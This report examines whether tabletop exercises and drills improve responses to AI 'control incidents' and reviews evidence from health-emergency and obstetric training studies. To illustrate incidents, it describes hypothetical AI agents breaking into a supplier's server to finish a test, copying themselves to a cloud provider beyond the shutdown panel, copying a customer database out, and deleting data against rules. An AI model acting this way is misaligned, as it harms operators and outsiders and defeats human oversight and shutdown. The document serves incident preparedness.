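# Do tabletop exercises improve the response to AI incidents?

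## What the exercises are and what it would mean for them to work

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which people say what they would do as an emergency scenario unfolds. Hospitals, city governments and banks have long held such exercises, often alongside others in which staff carry out part of the response. AI developers and governments now rehearse for emergencies in which an AI agent (a system that acts on its own to pursue a goal) does something harmful that nobody told it to do. It is much harder to establish whether rehearsing improves the real response than whether participants find it useful.

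### Four kinds of exercise

Emergency managers in the United States take most of their vocabulary for exercises from the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the federal exercise doctrine. It classifies tabletop exercises as "discussion-based". Drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises are "operations-based", because participants act as well as talk.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a hypothetical incident without deploying any equipment. At an AI company, a facilitator might tell the heads of security, research, legal and communications that a stranger has emailed to complain about traffic from one of the company's test agents, and then ask who can stop the agent and who answers the email. *Exercise Descriptions*, a training page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), distinguishes a basic version,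 in which the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems, from an advanced one, in which new messages keep changing the situation and the players' decisions affect what happens next.

In a drill, people practice one specific task, such as revoking every credential that a test agent holds within ten minutes of the on-call engineer being told to start. A drill requires an existing procedure, so a company that has never decided how to revoke an agent's credentials can't yet run this one.

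In a functional exercise, staff carry out command, communication or technical tasks in real time, without fully deploying in the field. The AI company's incident team might spend three hours responding to a simulated alert, paging colleagues, searching copied logs and shutting down a dummy agent, while a colleague plays the angry stranger over the phone.

A full-scale exercise adds the real movement of people and resources, usually across several organisations. The AI company, its cloud provider and a government agency might all respond at once, and engineers might pause real jobs on live systems. The category suits physical emergencies better than software incidents, where little has to travel. For software, the practical difference from a functional exercise is whether responders touch live systems and whether outsiders take part. Grance, Nolan and colleagues (2006), in *Guide to Test,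 Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities*, treat the full-scale exercise as the most comprehensive sort of functional exercise.

FEMA's *Continuum of Exercises* ranks the types in the same order by the planning and training time they require, with full-scale exercises requiring the most.

### From inject to corrective action

An inject is new information that the organisers give to participants at a set point in the scenario, such as "A hosting firm reports that your server has been scanning its network". For larger exercises, planners arrange the injects on a timeline and write the action they expect beside each one. They may also prepare a contingency inject to prompt players who miss that action. The prompt keeps the exercise moving, but it can hide a failure. Players would not get the prompt in a real incident, so somebody has to write down that they needed it.

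Facilitators lead the discussion in a tabletop exercise, and in operations-based exercises "controllers" deliver the injects and manage the pace. Evaluators watch and record without playing. The HSEEP manual recommends that they work from targets that specify a task, a quantity and a time limit. For an AI company, a target might be to stop every copy of the affected agent at both data centres within 15 minutes of the first alert.

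After the exercise, participants hold a debrief to discuss what went well and badly. The manual uses "hotwash" for the players' discussion and "debrief" for the one among controllers, facilitators and evaluators, but researchers who study training commonly use "debrief" for the players' discussion too. The organisers then write an after-action report, which describes what happened and recommends changes. Organisations write the same kind of report after real incidents.

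The recommendations become useful once they turn into corrective actions, which are specific changes, each with an owner and a deadline. But completing an action doesn't guarantee that it fixes the problem. In the manual's example of a good corrective action, the fictional Central City holds a seminar to clear up confusion among the organisations that respond to chemical spills. The city could hold the seminar on time, mark the action complete and still have confused responders. The manual does tell organisations to track each action to completion and to validate the ones they have implemented, and a repeat exercise would be the obvious way to validate this one.

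### Control incidents and near misses

The central definition, that of a control incident, comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance that the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber-defence agency (CISA) issued in October 2026. The guidance also recommends drills and simulations. A control incident is an event in which one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach limits set by their operator, whether those limits define the task or keep humans in oversight. The limits can be implicit. The event can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if no outsider is harmed.

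A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. For example, engineers might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment has had an open internet connection for a week, but that no agent used it. The discovery would still reveal a gap in the controls.

The guidance uses the term "SI control incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI in general. The White House introduced the term in an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. Federal agencies must use it, but existing legal definitions stay the same for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). Elsewhere the word usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and some agencies still say AI. So an ordinary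 coding agent could cause a "super intelligence control incident" by deleting the wrong database against its operator's rules.

NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An agent that breaks into a supplier's server because that is the quickest way to finish a test has caused a control incident. If it broke in because an attacker had planted instructions in a web page it was reading (a "prompt injection"), the cause is an attack. The supplier might see identical traffic in both cases.

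People can also turn AI systems against others. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) describes cyber-defence guidance on AI-fuelled attacks against government agencies and critical infrastructure. In other incidents, the AI system may be the target. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's first AI exercise dealt with incidents that threatened the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system or of systems and information connected with it. NIST draws the boundary less firmly, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

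A control incident starts with what the AI system itself does, while a cybersecurity incident is defined by what comes under threat, such as a computer network or the data on it. This difference affects what a team needs to rehearse. A company under attack has to look for an intruder and guess its tools and intentions. In a control incident, the company runs the agent, probably has its logs, and may be able to switch it off at once if somebody notices the problem and has the authority to act. The company may also have to call someone it doesn't know and admit that its own system did the damage. A team could be well rehearsed for a stolen password without having practised any of this.

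The two can overlap, since an agent acting on its own can compromise somebody else's network. But control incidents also include events outside computer security, such as an agent making unauthorised payments or moving machinery without permission.

### Practice and diagnosis

An exercise can help in two ways. It can give people practice, so that they become faster or make better decisions. It can also serve as diagnosis, exposing faults in the plan that somebody then repairs. The HSEEP manual says exercises can do both. Grance and colleagues distinguish them more sharply, writing that training teaches people their roles, an exercise checks the plan, and a test checks that the equipment works.

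Research on health emergencies shows a similar division. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) report that earlier studies found gains in individuals' knowledge, competence and confidence, and that exercises helped organisations find gaps in their plans. They describe the effect on performance in real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research.

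An exercise can give people good practice at carrying out a plan but fail to diagnose the plan's flaws. Suppose a company drills its engineers until they can use the main control panel to stop an AI agent in under a minute. The agent can also start copies of itself at a second cloud provider, which the panel doesn't control. The drill never covers that case, so the engineers get very good at carrying out the plan without learning that it would leave those copies running.

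The reverse also happens. Suppose a group discovers during a two-hour tabletop exercise that nobody on duty at weekends may stop a training run. This is a gap in decision rights, the rules for who may order a given step. The company then gives the weekend engineer that authority. A year later the participants have forgotten the exercise, but the next weekend incident still goes better because the engineer can stop the run.

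If the aim is diagnosis, a session in which everything goes wrong may therefore be a very good exercise, even though participants may leave it less confident than they arrived, and with reason. Under the manual, organisers should remind players of a tabletop exercise that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment". This matters for diagnosis because people who fear a bad mark have a motive to hide the confusion that the exercise is meant to find. Practice and diagnosis also call for different scenarios. Repeating a sound procedure suits practice, while an awkward case that the plan's writers never considered is more likely to reveal a fault.

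### The chain from exercise to outcome

For an exercise to improve the response to a later incident, several things have to be true:

1. The scenario resembles the real event in the ways that matter.
2. Participants learn something, or somebody finds a fault.
3. If there was a fault, somebody fixes it.
4. The learning, or the fix, lasts until the incident.
5. The people who learned are on duty that day, or the corrected plan is the one in force.
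6. The better response changes the outcome.

An exercise does not have to closely resemble a real incident to help with it. Deciding who may stop a model run helps in almost any control incident, but skill at revoking credentials helps only if the agent depends on credentials that the company can revoke. Lessons that only one person remembers are no help if that person has changed jobs or is asleep when the alert arrives. A written fix survives staff turnover better, but it can go out of date as agents' tools and permissions change. For example, a shutdown procedure written for one system may not work on its successor.

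The last condition is easy to overlook. Time to detect runs from the start of harmful activity to the first alert that responders recognise as an incident, and time to contain runs from that alert until the activity stops. Suppose an agent copies a customer database to an outside server in 20 minutes, and the first alert arrives after two hours. Training that cuts the team's time to contain from an hour to ten minutes greatly improves its response but doesn't prevent the copying. The faster response may prevent further harm, but the money would have been better spent on monitoring to prevent this loss.

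The benefit of practice depends on five of these conditions (all except the repair of faults). If, for illustration, each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Strong evidence that participants learn is therefore compatible with a modest effect on real incidents.

### A scale for the evidence

Studies of exercises measure very different things. It helps to sort them with a standard tool for evaluating workplace training, the four levels that the American professor Donald Kirkpatrick set out in the late 1950s.

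| Level | What evaluators look at | Example for an AI-agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | What participants thought of it | Most of the incident team rate the session as useful |
| Learning | Knowledge or skill that participants can show | An engineer revokes an agent's credentials in four minutes, down from twelve |
| Behaviour | What people do in their real work | During a real alert, the engineer stops the run without waiting for a director |
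| Results | What happens to the organisation and to others | Time to contain falls, and fewer outside systems suffer damage |

Good performance in a simulation, however realistic, counts as learning, because Kirkpatrick used "behaviour" only for conduct on the job. Self-reported confidence is closer to reaction as evidence about incident response, although later versions of the model put it under learning, because it describes how participants feel rather than anything they were observed doing.

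Kirkpatrick had trainees in mind, so the levels fit practice better than diagnosis. They also apply to diagnosis fairly easily, because finding a fault is a kind of learning by the organisation, and a repair that changes how staff work corresponds to behaviour. Whether the repair reduced any harm falls under results.

A higher level does not make a study more trustworthy, because the levels describe what researchers measured, not how well they isolated the cause. Companies that hold exercises may also employ more security staff and buy better monitoring. If they then suffer less damage, the exercises may explain little of the difference, a problem called confounding. A randomised experiment that measures only learning can show whether exercises improve learning more reliably than a survey of real losses can show whether they reduce losses.

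## What reviews of health-emergency exercises have found

Several reviews have examined studies of health-emergency exercises. Most of the studies measure what participants thought or learned, and only a handful follow them into a real emergency. None of the reviews covers AI agents, but a mass-casualty incident and a control incident share some problems, such as deciding who is in command and passing information between organisations that rarely work together.

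### Four reviews with different questions

*What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) is the largest review. It is a scoping review, a survey of what research exists on a topic. Skryabina and colleagues searched four medical databases for evidence on exercises that prepare health professionals for emergencies, and found 86 studies published between 1990 and September 2015, 65 of them from the United States. The main findings were that exercises increased knowledge and confidence and revealed gaps in plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on job practices or on the response to a real emergency, and Skryabina and colleagues concluded that it was unclear whether the gains lasted or improved real responses.

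Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, searched for English-language articles published in peer-reviewed journals from 2014 onwards. They narrowed 16,766 results to 29 papers on drills and on tabletop, functional and full-scale exercises. They did not sort outcomes by Kirkpatrick level. The evaluation methods they list are mostly questionnaires, tests, checklists, observation and interviews, and none involves watching staff respond to a real emergency. Their abstract calls exercises "an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response", but later in the paper they write that effectiveness for whole institutions is difficult to demonstrate without evidence of a long-term benefit. The studies they collected support this later statement much better than the claim in the abstract.

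The 2025 review by Chambers and colleagues is a rapid review, which takes some shortcuts to produce an answer sooner. In June 2024 they searched for English-language studies published since 2013 in member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and they also rechecked the 86 studies in the 2017 review. They kept 15 studies, eight of them from the 2017 review, so the two reviews are not independent. They wanted to know how public-health agencies should design exercises, and excluded studies that reported only outcomes. Their review therefore can't show whether exercises work, and it doesn't count how many studies measured behaviour or results.

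The review's design advice also rests on weak evidence. Ten of the 15 studies each describe a single exercise, and many of the lessons are reflections by the people who developed the exercise. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) is the review closest to the question here, because it covers only tabletop exercises and sorts their outcomes by Kirkpatrick level. The reviewers searched in June 2025 and again in May 2026 for English-language studies published since 2015. Studies had to report a measurable outcome, and the exercise had to concern disaster response before patients reach hospital or as they arrive. The reviewers excluded purely military, corporate and cybersecurity exercises.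 From 2,441 records, they included 13 studies from nine countries, with between 12 and 230 participants each.

Those 13 exercises were all called tabletop exercises but had little else in common. In two, individuals practised a fixed procedure for sorting casualties by urgency, which is closer to a drill than to a facilitated discussion. In seven, participants made command and clinical decisions as a scenario unfolded, and the remaining four dealt with coordination between organisations.

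### How many studies reached behaviour or results

Two other reviews sorted studies by Kirkpatrick level. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) covered studies of full-scale exercises published from 2001 to 2021. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (de Rooij, Belfroid and colleagues, 2020) covered studies of courses, training and exercises up to September 2018.

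| Review | What it covers | Studies | Reaction | Learning | Behaviour | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashanth and colleagues | Tabletop exercises for mass-casualty incidents | 13 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| Pek and colleagues | Full-scale disaster exercises | 20 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| de Rooij and colleagues | Education, training and exercises for infectious disease | 62 | 45 | 45 | 9 | 4 |

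A study can appear in several columns. The numbers count studies that measured something at each level, whether or not they found a benefit.

Only three studies in the tabletop review are listed under behaviour or results. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), a survey of health staff who responded to the Manchester Arena bombing, is listed under both. So is a study of a Swedish disaster-medicine programme. Some of its participants became preparedness coordinators or trainee instructors (behaviour), and the programme led to a simulation platform, further courses and revised contingency plans (results). The third, an American study of a simulated school-bus crash with a two-year follow-up of hospital preparedness, is listed under results only.

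Only one of the 13 studies concerns a real emergency. Running more courses is a result, but it doesn't show that any patient got help sooner.

The only study at the higher levels in the full-scale review is more direct. It covers a school shooting in Highlands Ranch, Colorado, six months after a full-scale exercise. The researchers examined how responders performed their tasks, how long they took and how many patients died.

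The infectious-disease review has more entries at the higher levels, partly because its definitions are looser. de Rooij and colleagues accepted participants' own accounts of how their behaviour had changed. One of their four system-level studies, an Australian influenza exercise with people pretending to be patients, relied on staff's own assessments of the system's performance.

Studies of newer training technology show the same pattern. Saouli, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness*, reviewed virtual reality, screen-based simulations and similar tools. Of 25 completed studies, one evaluated training at the level of behaviour and none at the level of results. *Monitoring and evaluation in disaster management courses* found a similar pattern for courses, with 41 studies evaluating reaction, 57 evaluating learning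 and seven evaluating behaviour.

### What ratings on the day can show

After a pandemic tabletop exercise in Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants who filled in the evaluation agreed they were better prepared for a future health emergency, according to *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*. They may well be right, but they answered before their preparedness had been tested in an emergency.

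Confidence can also rise for bad reasons. Suppose everyone at an AI company's tabletop exercise agrees that the duty manager can stop a training run, but nobody checks whether the manager has the necessary access. Participants will leave reassured. If the manager lacks access, the exercise has given participants a false belief about their own plan, and a confidence survey would record this as a success.

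Many participants also do not answer the surveys. de Rooij and colleagues list an American programme of 38 exercises in which 1,145 of 5,892 tabletop participants, or 19%, responded. In a training course for the US response to the Zika virus, all 120 participants answered at the time, but only 59 answered the follow-up. Those who found the training useful may be more willing to reply, which would make the average rating too high.

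These weaknesses affect the table's learning column as well as its reaction column. De Rooij and colleagues write that tests and demonstrations measure knowledge and skill better than self-assessment does, but they counted self-assessments as learning too. In the tabletop review, eight studies used knowledge tests, and five used participants' ratings of their own knowledge, competence or preparedness.

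Prashanth and colleagues add a category, "applied learning," for studies in which researchers assessed performance during the exercise in a structured way, for example by scoring how accurately participants sorted casualties. Eight of the 13 studies qualify, but a score from the exercise can't show how long the skill lasts. Only one of the 13 tested what participants still remembered later, after a delay of one week.

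### Why a comparison group matters

Many researchers test participants before and after an exercise and attribute the improvement to the exercise. But people often do better the second time they take a test because they have seen the questions, and they may also have learned from something else. Four of the tabletop exercises in the review by Chambers and colleagues came with training beforehand, so a rise in scores from before the training to after the exercise could be due to either.

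A comparison group can greatly change the estimated benefit of an exercise. In a made-up example, staff at one hospital average 60% on a test of the emergency plan, take part in a two-hour tabletop exercise, and then average 75%. Similar staff at another hospital spend the two hours reading the plan and go from 60% to 73%. The first hospital's scores alone would suggest that the exercise added 15 points, but the best estimate of its advantage over reading is two points.

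The only randomised trial in the tabletop review compared virtual-reality training with traditional methods, so it couldn't show what a tabletop exercise adds to no training. A trial that did compare an exercise with no training still wouldn't show whether the exercise is a better use of two hours of staff time than the alternatives, which is what a manager needs to know.

It is even harder to tell from a real emergency whether an exercise helped. If responders do well at a school shooting six months after an exercise, nobody knows how they would have done without it. They may have been good already, or the attack may have been easier to handle than others. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes how countries that had exercised together reported that this improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic. Their judgement followed a real emergency, but they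 were assessing themselves and could not compare their response with how they would have responded without the exercises.

Few of the reviewed studies can separate these explanations. All 20 studies in the full-scale review are observational, meaning that researchers did not assign anyone to take part in an exercise or go without one. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026), which searched the literature up to July 2025, found 17 studies, also all observational. They lacked the numerical data needed to pool their results.

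### The defence: rare emergencies and real gaps

Defenders of exercises have a reasonable explanation for the missing outcome studies. In *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* (2014), Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger point out that large public-health emergencies are too rare for researchers to do much statistical testing of what predicts a good response. Prashanth and colleagues add that real events are hard to link to any single training session, and that the lack of studies on behaviour and results doesn't prove that exercises fail.

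The lack of outcome studies is very weak evidence against exercises, because researchers would struggle to produce such studies even if exercises worked well. It isn't evidence in their favour either, and an organisation deciding how much to spend on a full-scale exercise still has no good estimate of the benefit.

The rarity of disasters doesn't justify the short follow-up either. Evaluators can repeat a scenario after six months, or check whether staff now follow the procedure they rehearsed, without waiting for a disaster. Prashanth and colleagues recommend both. Rarity is probably an even weaker justification for a company that runs AI agents. Such a company may go years without a serious control incident, but it will have many smaller alerts, and it could record how long its staff take to deal with each one before and after an exercise.

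The other part of the defence is that finding a gap in a plan is itself a useful result. This argument is stronger because it mostly doesn't depend on the missing comparison group. If an exercise reveals that the emergency contact list has the wrong number for the ambulance service, anyone can confirm the error by dialling, whatever other training the staff have had. A comparison would only be needed to show that the exercise found the error more cheaply or reliably than reading through the list.

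The value of using exercises to find faults depends on whether they find the faults that matter, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* describes exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa in which participants gave their lowest ratings to the identification of key gaps. These ratings have the usual weaknesses of self-report, but politeness would not explain why participants rated this item lowest.

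Somebody also has to fix the fault, and Mahdi and colleagues note that understanding a weakness does not guarantee improvement. For *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (2025), Farahmandnia, Sartipi and colleagues interviewed 23 managers in the Iranian health system who had run disaster exercises. The problems they described included exercises that nobody evaluated, the lack of a corrective action plan afterwards, and leaders who treated drills as a performance. Interviews with 23 people can't establish how common these problems are, even in Iran. But an organisation that has them may go into its next emergency with the same faults in its plan, despite having run an exercise to find them.

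## Controlled experiments on rehearsal and debriefing

Randomised trials of tabletop exercises are scarce, and the only one that Prashanth and colleagues found gives no estimate of how a tabletop exercise compares with a lecture or a live exercise. The experimental evidence is better for debriefs, which usually follow an exercise, and for emergency training in maternity wards, where researchers can measure injuries to babies as well as test scores.

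### How much a debrief adds

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 31 studies that measured performance before and after a debrief. The studies contained 46 separate samples, with 2,136 individuals or teams in total. A debrief had to involve participants actively, so a manager telling staff what they did wrong would not qualify. It also had to aim at improvement rather than judgement, concern a specific event and draw on more than one source of information.

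The average standardised effect size was d = 0.67. This is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary. Standardising lets researchers combine studies that used different measures, such as minutes and marks. If response teams took 40 minutes on average to shut down a misbehaving agent, with a standard deviation of nine minutes, an effect of 0.67 would save them about six minutes. With a standard deviation of three minutes, it would save about two. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Effective debriefings in the clinical setting* warns against applying these labels rigidly, because a small effect on an outcome such as suicide rates can matter a great deal.

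Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also describe 0.67 as a 25% improvement. Their percentages match a change in percentile rank. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team with a debrief would outperform about 75% of teams without one, rather than 50%. The 25% figure does not mean that teams finish 25% faster or make 25% fewer mistakes.

Keiser and Arthur (2021), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)*, combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a larger average effect of 0.79. Their outcomes included satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance, according to QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* (2021), a summary for child-welfare agencies. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted only performance, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

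There are reasons to expect a smaller benefit than either average. The 2013 average drops to 0.54 without three outliers that found very large effects. The average effect was 0.58 in studies with objective measures, compared with 1.07 in studies that relied on somebody's rating. And 29 of the 46 samples had no separate control group, so some of the improvement could have come from doing the task a second time. Repetition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the samples with a separate control group showed a similar average effect (0.72, or 0.52 without the outliers).

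Both reviews estimate the effect of the discussion after an event. They can't show how much people learned from the event itself.

### Which debriefs work better

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also compared different types of debrief. Several of the differences shrink or disappear without the three outliers, and others depend on very few samples.

| Type of debrief | Samples | Average effect (d) | Without outliers |
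|---|---|---|---|
| All debriefs | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Team debrief about the team, measured by team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Team debrief about the team, measured by individual performance | 6 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After a simulated task | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| After real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

The best-supported advice is to match the debrief to its purpose. If a company wants its incident team to coordinate better, the whole team should discuss how it worked together. Keiser and Arthur found that matching them this way helped consistently, as did reviewing an objective record of the event. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, so the evidence on records is mixed. But an AI company would need little extra work to use them, since its logs and chat messages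 may already record who did what and when.

The case for an expert facilitator is weaker than the table suggests, because only two samples lacked one. Keiser and Arthur found that teams did best when they led their own debriefs. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) compared the two methods directly in 40 operating-room teams that faced simulated crises. Teams improved with either method, with no significant difference between the two. A trial of this size could miss a modest difference, but on this evidence a company without a trained facilitator has little reason to skip the debrief.

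Participants may still prefer a facilitator. In *Facilitator-guided vs self-guided debriefing in immersive virtual reality paediatric emergency training*, a small randomised pilot, participants rated the guided debrief more effective. But teamwork scores improved by 1.2 points with a facilitator and 1.4 without, so participant feedback alone may be a poor basis for choosing a format.

There is also little agreement on how structured a debrief should be. Keiser and Arthur found that a high degree of structure helped in the military but made little difference in healthcare. In *Effects of using a cognitive aid on content and feasibility of debriefings*, a written guide helped groups cover the intended topics with less repetition, but had no detectable effect on teamwork in the final simulated case.

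Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations. The most relevant exception is a 2013 review by Couper and colleagues. *Rapid Response After-Action Review* reports that the review found structured debriefs after life-threatening emergencies improved resuscitation and patients' short-term outcomes. Hospital teams attempt resuscitation often, so they can soon apply what they discussed, whereas a company may wait much longer for its next control incident.

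### Shoulder dystocia training in Bristol

In shoulder dystocia, a baby's head has emerged but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pubic bone. Staff must free the baby quickly, but pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that serve the arm. Established manoeuvres for this include the McRoberts position, in which staff bend the mother's legs back towards her abdomen.

Southmead Hospital in Bristol began a one-day course on childbirth emergencies in 2000, with a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia. *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared the hospital's records from 1996–99 with those from 2001–04. The condition was about equally common in both periods, with 324 cases in 15,908 births before training and 262 in 13,117 after. Staff used the McRoberts position in 29% of cases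 before training and 87% afterwards. Thirty of the 324 babies (9.3%) were injured before training, compared with six of the 262 (2.3%) afterwards.

In Kirkpatrick's terms, the study measured both behaviour and results, which was rare in the reviews of disaster exercises. Staff changed their behaviour in the ways the course had taught, which makes it easier to attribute the fall in injuries to the training.

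Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues (2016), in *Prevention of brachial plexus injury*, extended the comparison to 2009–12. Brachial plexus injuries fell from 7.4% of shoulder dystocia cases before training to 2.3% in the early years and 1.3% in the later ones. None of the 562 later cases led to an injury lasting more than 12 months.

The later improvement is partly an effect of how staff recorded cases. In *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of the course that grew out of the Bristol programme, Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) report 17,073 births in the later period. This means staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 3.3% of births, up from 2%. If trained staff notice and record milder cases, the injury rate per case falls even if no baby is better off. Measured per birth, which avoids this problem, injuries still fell from about 15 per 10,000 before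 training to 4.6 in the early years, but then only to 4.1 in the later ones.

The same thing could happen at an AI company. If an exercise teaches staff to report minor alerts they used to ignore, the average reported alert will be less serious, and the company's response may look better than it is.

Southmead also had no comparison hospital, so other changes around 2000 could have contributed to the improvement. A hospital that introduces training after an unusually bad year can also expect a better one whether or not the training works, an effect called regression to the mean. Saylor, Dria and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries*, describe a Texas hospital that introduced training after staff worried about a rise in injuries in 2023. Injuries then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, a difference that was not statistically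 significant. Companies that hold their first exercise just after a serious incident may also see an improvement that the exercise didn't cause.

### The randomised trials

A Dutch trial called TOSTI dealt with these problems by randomly assigning 24 obstetric units, half to a one-day course in a simulation centre and half to no such training. The course focused on teamwork, and 471 professionals took it. Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues (2017) followed 28,657 women and reported the trial in *Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome*. The primary outcome combined several complications, including severe bleeding, injuries from shoulder dystocia and low Apgar scores (ratings of a newborn's condition).

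Training made no difference to this combined outcome (odds ratio 1.0, where 1 means equal odds in both groups; 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.3), but injuries from shoulder dystocia fell by about half (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99). The trained units also used invasive treatment for severe bleeding about twice as often. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that the Dutch researchers later interpreted this as a change in practice that the training encouraged, rather than as harm to patients. They may be right, but the extra treatment is hard to count as a benefit without evidence that it helped the women.

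Team training would have looked like a clear success if it had been tested only in simulation. In *Effect of obstetric team training on team performance and medical technical skills*, Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues randomly assigned the obstetric departments of 24 Dutch hospitals to team training or no team training. In simulated emergencies, teams with the training used the appropriate procedures 83% of the time, against 46% for teams without it.

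The Scottish trial, THISTLE, tested the PROMPT course in 12 maternity units with a "stepped-wedge" design, in which every unit eventually gets the training, starting at a randomly assigned time. According to the *THISTLE* protocol, units started in groups of four at six-month intervals, and each sent four clinicians on a two-day course to prepare them to train their colleagues. Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues examined 87,204 births in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*. Their primary outcome was the proportion of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes after birth.

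This proportion rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after it. Papageorgiou and colleagues therefore discuss the trial under "worsened outcomes", but the raw rates don't account for changes over time. Adjusting for those changes and comparing units by assigned start date gave an odds ratio of 0.79, which suggests a benefit, although the interval of 0.63 to 1.01 just included no effect. Some units started earlier or later than assigned, and two never started. When the researchers used actual start dates instead, the odds ratio was 1.01.

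Lenguerrand and colleagues concluded that the training, as the units implemented it, had no effect, which is somewhat stronger than their results allow. The comparison by assigned start date keeps the protection of randomisation, and it can't rule out a useful benefit. Using actual start dates seems more realistic but loses some of that protection, because a unit's circumstances may affect both when it starts and how its patients fare. Several of the researchers, including Draycott and Crofts, had also worked on the Bristol studies, so hostility to the course is unlikely to explain their negative conclusion.

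Other trials also provide little evidence that training improves broad outcomes. *Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention* reports no effect on adverse outcomes among 8,123 Dutch women after 465 care professionals attended team training. Cochrane's *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome* (2020) reviews eight randomised trials and rates the certainty of the evidence. It concludes that training probably improves how teams perform in practice and probably reduces injuries from shoulder dystocia, although the injury finding is based on TOSTI alone. Training may make little or no difference to combined measures of harm.

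### Why the studies disagree

The Bristol and Dutch results conflict less than they appear to. Injuries from shoulder dystocia fell in both places, but the Dutch primary outcome combined those injuries with complications that the course may have been unable to do much about. If the injuries made up, say, a tenth of all the complications, halving them would cut the total by only 5%, which the trial was far too small to detect.

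The training also differed. Southmead's staff took a mandatory course in their own hospital, which ran it for years. The Dutch staff spent one day at a simulation centre. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that several local programmes in Scotland left out shoulder dystocia. The researchers could not measure what share of staff had taken part, but they thought it unlikely that units had trained 90–95% of staff within a year, the coverage associated with good results elsewhere.

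Papageorgiou and colleagues, whose hospital in Germany runs PROMPT, conclude that the course works if hospitals use the authentic materials, include teamwork training and repeat it annually. Of the 42 studies they reviewed, 37 reported improvements. But many had no randomised comparison, and hospitals that see improvements may be keener to publish. People can also explain away any failure by saying that the hospital did not implement the course properly. This explanation would be more convincing if researchers defined proper implementation in advance and tested it in a randomised trial. Even if it is correct, the benefit to a health service that buys the course depends on how its hospitals deliver it.

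The evidence is strongest for practising a specific procedure that staff know prevents a specific injury. There is much weaker evidence that a day of general teamwork training improves the overall outcomes of emergencies.

### How fast the skill fades

van de Ven, Fransen and colleagues (2017), in *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline*, divided the year after the Dutch course into quarters. In the first three months, injuries from shoulder dystocia occurred in 0.06% of births in trained units and 0.26% in the others. They found no significant reduction in any later quarter, and suggested repeating the training every three months.

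The evidence for that interval is weak. If births were spread evenly over the year and between the groups, the first-quarter percentages represent roughly two injuries in one group and nine in the other. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial. With so few injuries, the lack of a significant difference later in the year doesn't show that the benefit had gone.

Tests of individual skill suggest that it decays more slowly and less uniformly. Papageorgiou and colleagues cite research in which many participants kept their shoulder dystocia skills for six to 12 months, while others needed to practise more often. In that research, factual knowledge declined measurably within six months. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* cites a study in which better management of shoulder dystocia lasted more than 12 months.

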